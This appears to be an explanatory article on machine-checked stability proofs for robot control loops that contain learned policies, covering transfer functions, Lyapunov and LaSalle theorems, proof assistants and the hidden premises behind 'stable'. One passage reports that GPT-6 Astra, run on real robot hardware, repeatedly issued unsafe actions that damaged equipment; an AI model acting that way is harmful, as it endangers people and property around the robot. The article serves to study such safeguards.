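# Machine-checked stability proofs for robot control loops that contain a learned policy

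## The control loop, the learned policy and the proof assistant

A stability proof for a robot is a mathematical argument that the robot's motion settles down or at least stays within limits. Control engineers have written such proofs by hand since the nineteenth century. In a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI writes the argument in a formal language and a computer program verifies every step. Many robots now take their commands from trained neural networks, which are very hard to reason about formally. Such a robot usually keeps some conventional control software around the network, and a machine-checked proof can cover that software. How far the proof applies to the whole robot depends on several premises, most of which the proof does not cover.

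### A loop small enough to check by hand

The plant is the physical system that an engineer wants to control, here the robot with its motors, load and surroundings. In feedback control, a controller uses measurements of the plant to compute commands for it, so an error in the motion changes later commands. The plant and controller, connected this way, form the closed loop.

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, say the tilt of a balancing robot away from upright, with a single command u, the push from its motors. (A real balancing robot needs at least a second number, for how fast it is tilting.) Suppose the plant follows

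x' = x + u,

where x' is the rate of change of x and time runs in seconds. With the motors off, u = 0 and the tilt feeds its own growth: x(t) = x(0)eᵗ, so a tilt of 0.01 becomes 1 in about 4.6 seconds. Now let the controller push back with three times the tilt, u = −3x. The equation becomes x' = −2x, its solution is x(0)e⁻²ᵗ, and any tilt halves every 0.35 seconds. The law u = −3x is the base controller, the conventional feedback law that stabilises the modelled plant without any learned part.

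A learned policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns observations into commands. Let it add an amount w to the command, so that u = −3x + w. Then

x' = −2x + w.

If the policy holds w at 1, the tilt settles at 0.5, where the two terms cancel. The wrapper is everything around the policy that is not learned, including the base controller.

Engineers often study such a loop through the Laplace transform, which turns a function of time f(t) into a function of a complex number s, F(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(t)e⁻ˢᵗ dt. Its use is that the transform of x' is sX(s) − x(0), so a differential equation turns into algebra. Starting from x(0) = 0, the loop becomes sX = −2X + W, and therefore

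X/W = 1/(s + 2).

This ratio of output to input is the transfer function from w to x. A pole is a value of s at which a transfer function becomes infinite, and this one has a pole at s = −2. A pole at p contributes a term eᵖᵗ to the motion, which decays when p has a negative real part. The plant alone has the transfer function 1/(s − 1) from u to x, whose pole at +1 gives the growing eᵗ from before. The base controller moves this pole to −2.

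The transfer function from w to x does not specify where w comes from, and a policy with a camera can measure the tilt, so w can depend on x. Suppose training produces w = 3x. Then x' = −2x + 3x = x, and the robot falls exactly as it did with the motors off. The transfer function is still 1/(s + 2) and its pole is still at −2, so a theorem about that pole would remain true even as the robot fell.

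### What learned policies are in 2026

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are a large family of robot policies. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions. A VLA takes in camera images, an instruction in words and, for robot arms, usually the robot's joint readings. It usually outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions.

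Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes them slow for robot control. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, runs at about 6 hertz on a desktop graphics card. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, which the robot then executes at up to 50 hertz.

At 6 hertz, the policy receives a new observation every sixth of a second. In that time, a small tilt grows by 18 percent in the bare, unstable plant but shrinks by 28 percent when the base controller is running. This is a good engineering reason to run a fast conventional loop under a slow policy, even if no one plans to prove anything about the system.

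General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts how an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. With no fine-tuning for the robot or the tasks, Astra averaged 22.48 percent success over 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which scored 19.34 percent. The older GPT-5.5, with the same software, scored 0.88 percent.

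The same researchers then tried Astra on real hardware but had to stop because it repeatedly issued unreasonable or unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment. Conventional software ran between the model and the motors throughout, but Zhang and colleagues state that this software does not guarantee safe or collision-free execution.

The direct remedy would be to prove properties of the network itself. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey attempts to do this and observe that the complexity that makes these policies useful also limits confidence in them. A wrapper is far smaller than the network, and people can write down exactly what it does.

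### Three ways to wire a policy into a loop

In the set-point wiring, the policy chooses where the robot should go and an inner loop takes it there. Astra worked this way on RoboDojo. It chose a target position and orientation for the robot's hand, and non-learned software turned the target into a path for the joints and executed it at 25 hertz. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with a clamp, a rule that reduces the policy's output to an allowed size. In each control step, the hand can move at most 2 centimetres and turn at most 0.1 radian, and no joint can turn more than 0.05 radian. The clamp does not limit the total movement over several steps, so 25 full steps in one direction still move the hand half a metre.

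The policy in the small loop can also supply set-points. It chooses a target r, and the controller applies u = −3(x − r) − r, where the last term is the input needed to hold the plant at r. This simplifies to u = −3x + 2r, which is the same loop as before with w = 2r. If r is fixed, x settles at r.

In the correction wiring, a base controller supplies most of the command and the policy adds a correction, an arrangement that x' = −2x + w already describes. This design is attractive because the robot still works when w = 0. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a roughly similar system, in which Astra received a trajectory from the VLA π0.5 and either kept it or corrected it locally. About 86 percent of the executed steps followed π0.5. The pair succeeded on 24 of 50 simulated task instances, against 13 for Astra alone. But π0.5, which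 replaces the base controller here, is also a neural network, so a proof about the wrapper would have no explicit control law like u = −3x to use.

In the refusal wiring, the policy proposes an action and a monitor, a program that checks a stated condition at run time, can reject it. The RoboDojo software also worked this way. If Astra requested a hand height outside the range from 0.7 to 1.565 metres, the software returned an error message and the arm did not move. Whether a rejection is safe depends on what the robot does instead. An arm over a table can usually stay still without harm. The balancing robot falls if u is set to 0, but returns upright if w is set to 0 and the base controller stays on.

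*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes refusal much further. Its language model writes, in the proof assistant Lean, the conditions that any valid motion for the task must meet, but never picks the motion itself. A solver then searches for a candidate, a verifier checks the candidate against every condition for all the object positions that the camera measurements allow, and the robot runs only what passes. On RoboDojo this reached 73.8 percent success. The comparison with Astra's 22.48 percent is loose, because *LEAP* used a different language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5). On another benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 48 percent of instances when it acted directly, 61.5 percent when it wrote conditions for a single execution, and 95 percent when it could also replan once. These figures measure task success, and the verifier certifies a planned motion, not the stability of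 a feedback loop.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is software in which a person or an AI writes a proof and a small program, the kernel, checks every step. HOL Light, Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants. HOL Light and Isabelle descend from Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and research assistants developed in the 1970s. According to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), Milner's early experiments kept running out of memory, and the solution was to stop storing proofs. Milner made "theorem" a protected data type that only the logic's inference rules could produce. Any theorem in memory must therefore have come from a valid chain of inferences, even if nobody kept the chain.

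HOL Light has ten such rules and three axioms, and Harrison's paper *HOL Light* lists them on little more than a page. A typical rule takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u. According to Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, the whole kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml code, so one person can read all of it.

Hardly anyone writes proofs at that level. Users work with tactics, which are programs that break goals into simpler ones or prove them outright, and with larger automatic procedures. Harrison shows one procedure that takes a single call to prove that if |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d, then |(a + b) − c| < d + e. Control proofs are full of inequalities like this. The procedure is several dozen pages of code outside the kernel. It may well contain mistakes, but a mistake makes the call fail or, at worst, return some other true theorem, because every step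 still has to pass through the ten rules. For the same reason, the result does not depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

Lean achieves the same result through type checking. A statement in Lean is a type, a proof is a term of that type, and the kernel checks that the term has the type. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, are building a library of control theory in Lean. In one test example, they prove that the rest point at zero of the system x' = −rx is asymptotically stable for every r > 0, meaning that motions that start near zero stay near it and converge to it. With r = 2, this system is the small loop with w = 0.

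A theorem in any of these systems has the form "if these hypotheses hold, then this conclusion holds". The kernel guarantees the passage from hypotheses to conclusion. It does not check that the hypotheses are true of anything. For the small loop, with the policy included, a useful theorem would be this one:

Suppose that for all t ≥ 0 the plant follows x' = x + u, the controller computes u = −3x + w, and |w| ≤ 1. If |x(0)| ≤ 1/2, then |x(t)| ≤ 1/2 for all t ≥ 0.

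In the proof, the initial tilt contributes at most e⁻²ᵗ/2 to x(t), the policy contributes at most (1 − e⁻²ᵗ)/2, and the two bounds add up to 1/2.

### Five premises behind "this robot is stable"

Concluding from that theorem that the robot is stable requires five premises. A machine-checked proof may be able to establish a given premise, may only be able to assume it, or may be unable to express it.

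1. The stability proved is the kind wanted. The theorem keeps the tilt within 1/2 and does not promise to bring it back to zero; with w stuck at 1, the robot ends up leaning at 1/2 for good. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. The word "stable" also covers properties further apart than these. Rashid, Siddique and Hasan (2018), in *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies*, used HOL Light to prove stability conditions for lines of automated vehicles, and there a stable line is one in which a spacing error shrinks from each vehicle to the one behind it.

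2. The formal statement means what the engineer means, and the prover is sound. Doll and Shames warn that Lean gives no guarantee about definitions, and that a slight change to one can make a wrong statement provable. Hypotheses can go wrong just as easily. If someone types |x(0)| ≤ −1/2 by mistake, no starting tilt satisfies the condition, the theorem becomes trivially true, the kernel accepts it, and it applies to no robot at all. Faults in the provers themselves do occur, though they seem the smaller worry.

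3. The policy stays within the bound assumed of it. The theorem takes |w| ≤ 1 as a hypothesis. The policy w = 3x breaks it as soon as the tilt passes 1/3, and from then on the theorem is silent about a robot that is falling over. A clamp in the wrapper changes the situation: if it cuts w to the range from −1 to 1, the same bad policy can push the tilt towards 1/2 and no further. The hypothesis is then a fact about a few lines of ordinary code, and nobody has had to learn anything about the network.

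4. The running code is the controller in the theorem. In the theorem, u equals −3x + w at every instant. A computer reads x at intervals and holds u constant in between. If it reads only once a second, then even with w = 0 each reading is about 2.4 times the one before, with the sign reversed, and the robot swings ever more widely under a controller whose stability proof is correct. Fan and colleagues close part of this gap in their own setting by tying each verified plan to its joint commands, so that the robot receives exactly the commands that passed the check.

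5. The robot obeys the model. Put a load on the balancing robot so that its true behaviour is x' = 4x + u, and the base controller leaves x' = x, which is the fall of the original plant with its motors off. The proof has no error in it, and neither has the code. Fan and colleagues are explicit about this limit: their certificate does not cover whether the robot tracks its commands, whether the true scene lies within the measured ranges, or whether contact between gripper and object follows the laws they chose. Finding out takes measurements on the robot.

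## What it means for a loop to be stable

Control engineers use "stable" for several properties that usually occur together, though a loop can have some without the others. A proof assistant can check a theorem about any of them, so anyone who relies on such a theorem needs to know which property it is about.

### Stability from input to output

A system has bounded-input bounded-output stability if, starting from rest, every bounded input produces a bounded output. The small loop x' = −2x + w has this property, since an input with |w| ≤ 1 keeps |x| within 1/2. The plant x' = w lacks it, because a constant input of 1 makes x grow without limit. (Finite gain is a stricter version that also bounds the amplification.)

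Suppose a linear system's transfer function is a ratio of polynomials with no common factors, and the numerator's degree is no higher than the denominator's. Then bounded inputs always give bounded outputs exactly when every pole has a negative real part. The plant x' = w does not meet this condition because its transfer function, 1/s, has a pole at 0, where the real part is zero.

### A cancellation that hides an unstable pole

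Cancelling shared factors is harmless algebra, but it can remove the very pole that matters. The small plant 1/(s − 1) has a pole at +1. Suppose an engineer tries to get rid of it with the controller (s − 1)/(s + 1), which acts on the error r − x between a commanded tilt r and the actual tilt x. Controller and plant in series give

(s − 1)/(s + 1) · 1/(s − 1) = 1/(s + 1).

Closing the feedback loop turns a series transfer function L into L/(1 + L), so from command to output

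X/R = 1/(s + 2).

The only pole is at −2, and bounded commands produce bounded tilts. Now let a disturbance d, such as a gust of wind, add to the push of the motors at the plant's input. The transfer function from d to x is the plant divided by 1 + L:

X/D = (s + 1)/((s − 1)(s + 2)).

The pole at +1 is back. A steady disturbance of only 0.01 takes the tilt past 1 in about five seconds.

The equations in time show where the growth comes from. The controller has a state of its own, z, and the whole loop is

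x' = −2z + r + d,
z' = −x − z + r.

Subtracting one line from the other gives q' = q + d, where q = x − z. The command r cancels. If the loop starts from rest and d = 0, then q stays at 0 and the tilt follows x' = −2x + r, as X/R describes. Any disturbance, or any initial tilt that z does not match, makes q nonzero, and q then grows like eᵗ.

A machine-checked theorem that X/R = 1/(s + 2), with its pole at −2, would be correct, but it would assume zero initial conditions and no input except r. The robot falls as soon as either assumption fails. Exact cancellation is also impossible in hardware. If the controller's numerator is s − 1.01 instead of s − 1, even X/R has a pole near +1.003.

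Internal stability excludes such loops. A loop is internally stable if every transfer function from a signal injected anywhere in the loop to any signal in the loop has all its poles in the left half-plane. For one plant and one controller, checking four transfer functions is enough: those from the command and the plant-input disturbance to the plant's output and the controller's output. When neither model has superfluous states, the loop is internally stable exactly when its full state, here the pair (x, z), decays to zero once the inputs are zero. The small loop with its base controller is internally stable, since all four transfer functions have a single pole at −2.

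The distinction matters for a learned policy because the policy can enter the loop at different places. In the set-point wiring, it supplies r, so a theorem about X/R would appear to cover it. In the correction wiring, its output w enters at the same place as d, so with the cancelling controller even a tiny constant correction tips the robot over.

### Stability of the state

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defined stability through the state itself, with no mention of inputs. An equilibrium is a state in which an undisturbed system remains. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, give the standard definitions for an equilibrium at 0:

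- It is stable (often "Lyapunov stable") if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every motion starting within distance δ of 0 stays within distance ε of it at all later times.
- It is attractive if there is a δ > 0 such that every motion starting within distance δ converges to 0.
- It is asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attractive.
- It is exponentially stable if there are positive constants α, β and δ such that |x(t)| ≤ α|x(0)|e⁻ᵝᵗ whenever |x(0)| < δ.

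Stability and attractivity do not imply each other. If x' = 0, every state stays where it is, so 0 is stable but not attractive. For a joint that can turn through a full circle and moves at speed 1 − cos θ, the position θ = 0 is attractive but not stable. The joint stops only at θ = 0 and every motion ends there, but if it is nudged slightly past zero in its direction of travel, it makes almost a complete turn before it comes back.

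The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the motion converges to the equilibrium. For x' = −2x it is the whole line. Now suppose the motors can push no harder than 1, so the command u = −3x stops growing once the tilt reaches 1/3. Beyond that tilt the motion follows x' = x − 1, which is negative for tilts below 1, so the robot recovers, but positive at a tilt of 1.1, so the robot falls. The region of attraction is now only the tilts strictly between −1 and 1, even though the pole for small motions near upright is still at −2.

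### Lyapunov's theorem

The definitions quantify over all motions, and few robots have equations that anyone can solve. Lyapunov's theorem replaces the solutions with a single function. Suppose x' = f(x) with f(0) = 0, and take a differentiable function V with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other point near 0. Along a motion, V changes at the rate

V' = ∇V(x) · f(x),

which needs only f and the gradient of V. If V' ≤ 0 near 0, then 0 is stable. If V' < 0 at every point near 0 except 0 itself, then 0 is asymptotically stable.

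*How Deduction Systems Can Help You to Verify Stability Properties* (Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues, 2024) lays out the argument for control engineers. Given ε, there is a level k > 0 such that V is at least k everywhere on the sphere of radius ε. There is also a δ such that V stays below k within distance δ of 0. A motion that starts within that distance starts with V < k, and since V cannot rise, the motion never reaches the sphere.

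For the small loop without the policy, take V = x². Then

V' = 2x · (−2x) = −4x²,

which is negative except at 0, so upright is asymptotically stable. In the argument above, k is ε² and δ can be as large as ε. Because V' = −4V, Tan and Platzer's rule for exponential stability also applies and gives α = 1 and β = 2, exactly the decay of the known solution.

With the policy connected, V' = −4x² + 2xw. If |w| ≤ 1, V' is negative whenever |x| > 1/2, which proves the earlier bound of 1/2 without solving the equation. If w = 3x, then V' = 2x², and the proof correctly fails because the loop is unstable.

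In the cancellation example, the state is the pair (x, z). The function V = x² does not qualify because it is zero at x = 0, z = 1, and no other function can work because the loop is not stable. But an engineer who starts from X/R = 1/(s + 2) will write x' = −2x + r, set r to 0, and prove in one line that the resulting system is stable. That system omits z, and a proof assistant cannot detect the omission.

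### One theorem for points, sets and jumps

Doll and Shames wanted a definition in Lean that would cover more than a single point and a single kind of motion. They first restate the ε–δ condition without distances: for every neighbourhood U of the equilibrium there is a neighbourhood W such that motions starting in W stay in U. They then collect the neighbourhoods into a filter, which is a family of sets that contains the whole space, every superset of a member, and the intersection of any two members. A filter is stable if for every member S there is a member S′ such that every motion starting in S′ stays in S. This definition doesn't involve a point, so it also applies to the filter of neighbourhoods of a set K.

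Their version of Lyapunov's theorem describes the motion by a function Φ(t, x), the state at time t after starting from x. It has four main hypotheses:

1. V is continuous.
2. V is never negative, and is zero exactly on K.
3. V never increases along a motion.
4. For some level above zero, the set of states where V is at or below that level is compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded).

The conclusion is that K is stable. Time can be any ordered set, including the whole numbers, so the theorem covers a computer that acts in steps. If the computer in the small loop reads the tilt every tenth of a second, with w = 0, each reading is 0.79 times the one before and V = x² falls by 38 percent per step. The proof never uses continuity of Φ, so the theorem also covers hybrid systems, in which the state can jump. (Hypothesis 3 then has to hold across every jump, which is the hard part when a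 wrapper switches controllers.)

The version for sets suits learned policies particularly well. Suppose the policy computes w = g(x) from the current tilt x, and we know only that |g(x)| ≤ 1. The robot will probably not settle at 0, and 0 may not be an equilibrium. Let K be the interval from −1/2 to 1/2, and let V be the squared distance to K. Outside K the tilt always moves towards K, so K is stable for every such g, provided that the equation has unique solutions.

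Doll and Shames report that mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, currently has no theorem that solutions of differential equations exist for all time. A stability proof that starts from a general differential equation therefore has to assume this without proof. For the small loop with w = 0, one can avoid the assumption by writing the solution explicitly as Φ(t, x) = xe⁻²ᵗ.

### LaSalle's principle and the swing-up pendulum

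Lyapunov's theorem often proves only stability where an engineer expects convergence as well. Consider a hanging pendulum with friction and small swings, θ' = ω and ω' = −aθ − bω. The natural choice for V is the energy, aθ²/2 + ω²/2, and its rate of change is −bω². This is zero whenever ω = 0, which happens at the end of every swing, so the theorem proves that the pendulum is stable but not that it converges to equilibrium. Tan and Platzer prove convergence with a less obvious function, aθ²/2 + ((bθ + ω)² + ω²)/4, whose rate of change is strictly negative except at the equilibrium.

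LaSalle's invariance principle lets the engineer keep the energy as the Lyapunov function V. Let K be a compact set that no motion leaves, with V' ≤ 0 on K. Then every motion in K converges to the largest set of states with V' = 0 that no motion leaves. The pendulum can stay at ω = 0 only if θ = 0, so it converges to rest.

Cohen and Rouhling (2017), in *A Formal Proof in Coq of LaSalle’s Invariance Principle*, proved this principle in Rocq, then called Coq. In doing so, they found that several of LaSalle's hypotheses were unnecessary. The principle does not need an equilibrium at the origin, and V must be differentiable but its derivatives need not be continuous. They also proved a stronger conclusion, convergence to the set of points that motions in K approach again and again. They assumed, but did not prove, that solutions exist, are unique and depend continuously on the starting state.

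Rouhling (2018), in *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function*, then applied the principle to a published controller that swings a pole upright by pushing the cart it stands on. Rogelio Lozano and colleagues had written a hand proof for the controller. Here V combines the squares of the energy error, the cart's position and the cart's speed, and it falls at a rate proportional to the square of the cart's speed.

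Formalising the hand proof exposed a few mistakes, including a missing constant in the bound on the allowed starting states and a circular argument. The control force is well defined only if the denominator in its formula is nonzero, which holds as long as the state stays in K. Lozano and colleagues argued that the state stays in K because V never increases. But V is only known not to increase while the control force is well defined, so the argument assumed that the state stays in K in order to prove it. Rouhling repaired all the mistakes, and the original theorem is true.

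The theorem is weaker than "the pole ends up balanced". It guarantees that the cart returns to its starting point and that the pole's motion converges to a particular orbit that leads up to the vertical. An engineer would normally add a second controller to catch the pole near the top. The allowed starting states also exclude a pole hanging straight down at rest, because K requires more energy than that position has. The controller applies no force there, so the pole would stay down.

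Rouhling also assumed, without proof, that solutions exist and are unique. Eight years later, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, proved the missing theory of differential equations and used it to prove those assumptions for an algorithm that estimates a humanoid robot's tilt from its sensors. They showed that the estimation error always converges either to zero, which they proved is stable, or to a value corresponding to an estimate that is exactly upside down. The original hand proof also includes a claim that almost every starting state leads to the correct estimate, but Affeldt and colleagues have not formalised that part yet.

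### Proofs in KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover built for systems that mix programs with differential equations. Its logic includes the formula [x' = f(x)]P, which means that P holds at every moment of every motion. Tan and Platzer can therefore write the definition of stability almost word for word:

∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x (|x| < δ → [x' = f(x)] |x| < ε).

Tan and Platzer derive Lyapunov's theorem inside the logic, so the final result is a theorem about stability itself. Many earlier tools checked only the inequalities on V and left the rest to a textbook proof, which can let errors through. Tan and Platzer found that a rule for the stability of sets, suggested in a remark in Hassan Khalil's standard textbook, is unsound for unbounded sets. They also found that the stated conditions of a published method for generating Lyapunov functions omitted V(0) = 0, although the functions it generated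 were correct.

One of their examples is an inverted pendulum near upright, θ' = ω and ω' = aθ − bω − u, where aθ is the pull of gravity away from the vertical. With the control law u = k₁θ + k₂ω, they prove asymptotic stability for all k₁ > a and k₂ > −b. The condition k₁ > a requires the controller to push back harder than gravity pulls. An engineer can use these two conditions to choose the gains k₁ and k₂.

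Gleirscher and colleagues work through a similar proof and gather the side conditions on the parameters into one explicit formula. An engineer can then change the controller and rerun the proof, which will probably fail if the conditions have become too weak. However, their printed model places θ = 0 at the top but has a gravity term of −(g/l) sin θ, which pulls the rod back towards θ = 0 as if it were hanging. The deduction is valid for that equation, but the resulting conditions allow very weak control. For example, a = −0.01 for the position feedback and b = −0.2 for the damping satisfy them, yet an actual one-metre pendulum with those values would fall over.

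Both groups also replace sin θ with θ, because KeYmaera X's arithmetic handles polynomials much better than sines. For a hanging pendulum with a = b = 1, Tan and Platzer prove exponential convergence from every starting state. They warn that this is false for a real pendulum, which has a second equilibrium, balanced at the top, that the simplified equation lacks. KeYmaera X also sends some of its arithmetic to external programs such as Mathematica, so its theorems depend on those programs as well as on its kernel.

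### Safety and the task

Safety here means that the robot never enters a forbidden set of states. It does not require the state to converge. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, give a short Lean proof that if a system multiplies its state by *a* at each step, with |*a*| ≤ 1, a state that starts between −*r* and *r* stays there forever. The system is therefore safe if the forbidden states are those outside that interval. With *a* = −1, however, a nonzero state changes sign at every step and never converges.

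A stable loop can also be unsafe. Suppose someone's hand is in the space the robot sweeps through at tilts between 0.2 and 0.3. Released at 0.5, the small loop returns to upright, as the theorem guarantees, but the robot hits the hand on the way. A Lyapunov function does guarantee some safety without further proof, since a motion that starts with V ≤ c never leaves the region where V ≤ c. With V = x² and a start at 0.5, this rules out tilts beyond 0.5 but does not protect anything within that range.

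Tan and Platzer ask for separate proofs that a balancing controller never commands an unsafe torque, that the pendulum eventually reaches the upright position, and that this position is stable. Rouhling's slides *Formal Proofs for Control and Robotics* (2018) likewise list the swing-up controller's goal separately from its safety condition, which they give as "none/the cart stays near its starting point".

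Stability does not guarantee that a robot does its task. A balancing robot with w = 0 is asymptotically stable but will never deliver anything. If the policy supplies a wrong target, a stable loop reliably drives the robot to that target. In the set-point wiring, with r fixed, the small loop follows x' = −2(x − r), and (x − r)² is a Lyapunov function for any value of r. If the policy misreads an image and chooses r = 0.5 instead of 0, the robot covers 99 percent of the distance to 0.5 in 2.3 seconds and then stays close to it.

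Now put a person in the way at 0.3, and let the body push back like a spring with 18 units of force per unit of displacement. During contact the loop follows

x' = −2(x − 0.5) − 18(x − 0.3),

and the robot comes to rest at 0.32. This equilibrium is asymptotically stable from every starting state. Its pole is at −20, so the robot settles ten times faster against the person than it would in free air. It then presses with a constant force of 0.36 for as long as the target stays where it is. Many controllers add integral action, a term that accumulates past error until the error disappears. With that term the robot reaches its target of 0.5 exactly, and presses with a force of 3.6.

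## How HOL Light proves a transfer function and the stability of a linear loop

The stability of a linear loop depends on the poles of its transfer functions. A machine-checked proof that uses poles has to derive the transfer function from the differential equation and then show that every pole has a negative real part. HOL Light has a substantial library for deriving transfer functions but a much smaller one for locating poles.

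### The Laplace transform as a formal definition

Rashid and Hasan (2017), in *Formal Analysis of Linear Control Systems using Theorem Proving*, define the Laplace transform as a single integral over all t ≥ 0. An earlier HOL Light version integrated from 0 to b and then took the limit as b goes to infinity. The definitions are equivalent, but the single integral removes the need for a limit argument in later proofs.

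The Laplace transform's integral does not converge for every signal. When it doesn't, HOL Light's integral operator still returns a meaningless value, so theorems about the transform need a hypothesis that ensures convergence. For a given s, Rashid and Hasan require the signal f to be piecewise differentiable on every interval from 0 to b. They also require it to be of exponential order, which means that |f(t)| ≤ Meᵃᵗ for all t ≥ 0, for some constants M > 0 and *a* < Re(s).

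This condition has little to do with stability. The falling robot's tilt, 0.01eᵗ, satisfies it at s = 2, where its transform is 0.01. The tilt fails the condition only when the real part of s is 1 or less.

The derivative rule gives sF(s) − f(0) as the transform of f'. It requires f to be differentiable everywhere and both f and f' to satisfy the existence condition at s. The proof integrates by parts, and exponential order makes the leftover term f(T)e⁻ˢᵀ go to zero as T grows. Applying the rule n times gives sⁿF(s) for the n-th derivative, minus terms that contain the values at 0 of f and its first n − 1 derivatives.

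### From a differential equation to a ratio of polynomials

The main theorem covers any system with input v and output y that follows

α₀y + α₁y' + … + αₙy⁽ⁿ⁾ = β₀v + β₁v' + … + βₘv⁽ᵐ⁾,

where the α's and β's are constants. It concludes that

Y(s)/V(s) = (β₀ + β₁s + … + βₘsᵐ)/(α₀ + α₁s + … + αₙsⁿ).

For the small loop, the equation is 2x + x' = w, so α₀ = 2, α₁ = 1 and β₀ = 1, and the theorem gives 1/(s + 2). It has six hypotheses:

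1. *The output has derivatives up to order n, and the input up to order m, at every time.* A real signal must therefore be smooth. If a learned policy's output w jumps whenever a new action chunk arrives, x' = −2x + w jumps as well, and the tilt has a kink where it has no derivative. The formula 1/(s + 2) is still correct for such a signal, but this theorem does not prove it.
2. *The existence condition holds at s for both signals and all the derivatives involved.* No signal may grow faster than an exponential, and s must lie far enough to the right for the growth that does occur.
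3. *All initial conditions are zero.* The robot starts at rest, exactly upright. If the equation contains v', the input must also start at zero, which excludes a command that is already at its new value at time 0.
4. *The differential equation holds.* The physical robot enters the theorem here. Its coefficients must be constant and its response proportional to its input, so the load cannot change, the motors cannot reach their limit and the joints cannot stick.
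5. *V(s) is not zero.* This excludes a robot that someone releases from a tilt and leaves alone, since its input is zero throughout.
6. *The denominator is not zero at s.* The value of s must not be a root of the denominator.

Rashid and Hasan describe the last two hypotheses as conditions for a reliable design, but they only prevent division by zero. The proof is short once the derivative rule is available. It transforms both sides term by term, drops the initial values by hypothesis 3, and divides.

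None of the six hypotheses restricts where the roots of the denominator lie, so the theorem also holds for the bare plant, 1/(s − 1), which is unstable.

Rashid and Hasan also prove a version for the frequency response, which is the transfer function evaluated at s = iω. Because the real part of iω is zero, the existence condition needs a negative *a*, and only signals that decay exponentially satisfy it. A steady sine wave of frequency ω does not satisfy it, although engineers usually interpret the frequency response as the system's reaction to such a wave.

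The foundations took about 2,000 lines of HOL Light and 130 hours of work. Standard controllers, which Rashid and Hasan model as electrical circuits, took another 300 lines and 14 hours. For the PID controller, which adds up terms proportional to the error, its integral and its derivative, they derive the circuit's differential equation from Kirchhoff's current law. The resulting transfer function has a numerator of degree 2 and a denominator of degree 1, so the pole test for bounded inputs does not apply to that controller on its own. Most robots compute the PID law in software, and a proof about the circuit does not apply to the program.

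Rashid and Hasan wrote a tactic to spare control engineers this work. It takes a differential equation and the expected transfer function and automatically proves that they match, for systems up to order 20.

### The pitch loop of an underwater vehicle

Rashid and Hasan's main example is an unmanned submersible that controls its pitch, the angle of its nose above or below the horizontal, with a movable fin. The gain K₁ sets how strongly the fin reacts to a pitch error, and K₂ how strongly it reacts to the measured rate of pitching. The proved transfer function from commanded to actual pitch has the numerator 0.25K₁s + 0.1088K₁ and the denominator

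s⁴ + 3.456s³ + (3.207 + 0.25K₂)s² + (0.6106 + 0.1088K₂ + 0.25K₁)s + (0.1088K₁ + 0.0416).

With the tactic, the proof for the vehicle took 25 lines and about half an hour. The differential equation printed in the paper's text has 0.616 instead of 0.6106 and omits the pitch angle from its constant terms. The formal definition has neither error, and HOL Light checked only that definition.

The theorem holds for all values of K₁ and K₂, but it does not show which values make the vehicle stable. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion can be used to find them without computing the roots of the denominator. It arranges the denominator's coefficients in a table. *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026) states that the number of roots with positive real part equals the number of sign changes in the table's first column. The system is stable exactly when that column has no sign change and no zero.

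The coefficients fill the first two rows alternately, and each later row comes from the two above it by cross-multiplication. With K₂ = 0, for example, the first entry of the third row is (3.456 × 3.207 − 1 × (0.6106 + 0.25K₁))/3.456.

| Row | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| s⁴ | 1 | 3.207 | 0.0416 + 0.1088K₁ |
| s³ | 3.456 | 0.6106 + 0.25K₁ | |
| s² | 3.0303 − 0.07234K₁ | 0.0416 + 0.1088K₁ | |
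| s¹ | (1.7065 + 0.3374K₁ − 0.01808K₁²)/(3.0303 − 0.07234K₁) | | |
| s⁰ | 0.0416 + 0.1088K₁ | | |

The top two entries of the first column are positive, so the other three must be positive too. The s² row requires K₁ < 41.9. Given that, the s¹ row requires its numerator to be positive, which holds for K₁ between −4.14 and 22.80. The last row requires K₁ > −0.382. The vehicle is therefore stable for

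−0.382 < K₁ < 22.80.

At the upper limit, two poles reach the imaginary axis at ±1.35i, and the nose swings up and down every 4.65 seconds without settling. At the lower limit, a pole reaches 0. The loop stays stable at a slightly negative gain, which steers the wrong way, because the vehicle is stable even with K₁ = 0. Feedback from the rate sensor with K₂ = 1 raises the upper limit to about 25.9. The misprinted 0.616 would have lowered that limit only from 22.80 to 22.79.

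A cancelled factor could still hide an unstable pole, as in the balancing robot with the cancelling controller. Here nothing cancels, because the numerator's only root is s = −0.4352, and the denominator equals 0.134 there whatever the gains are.

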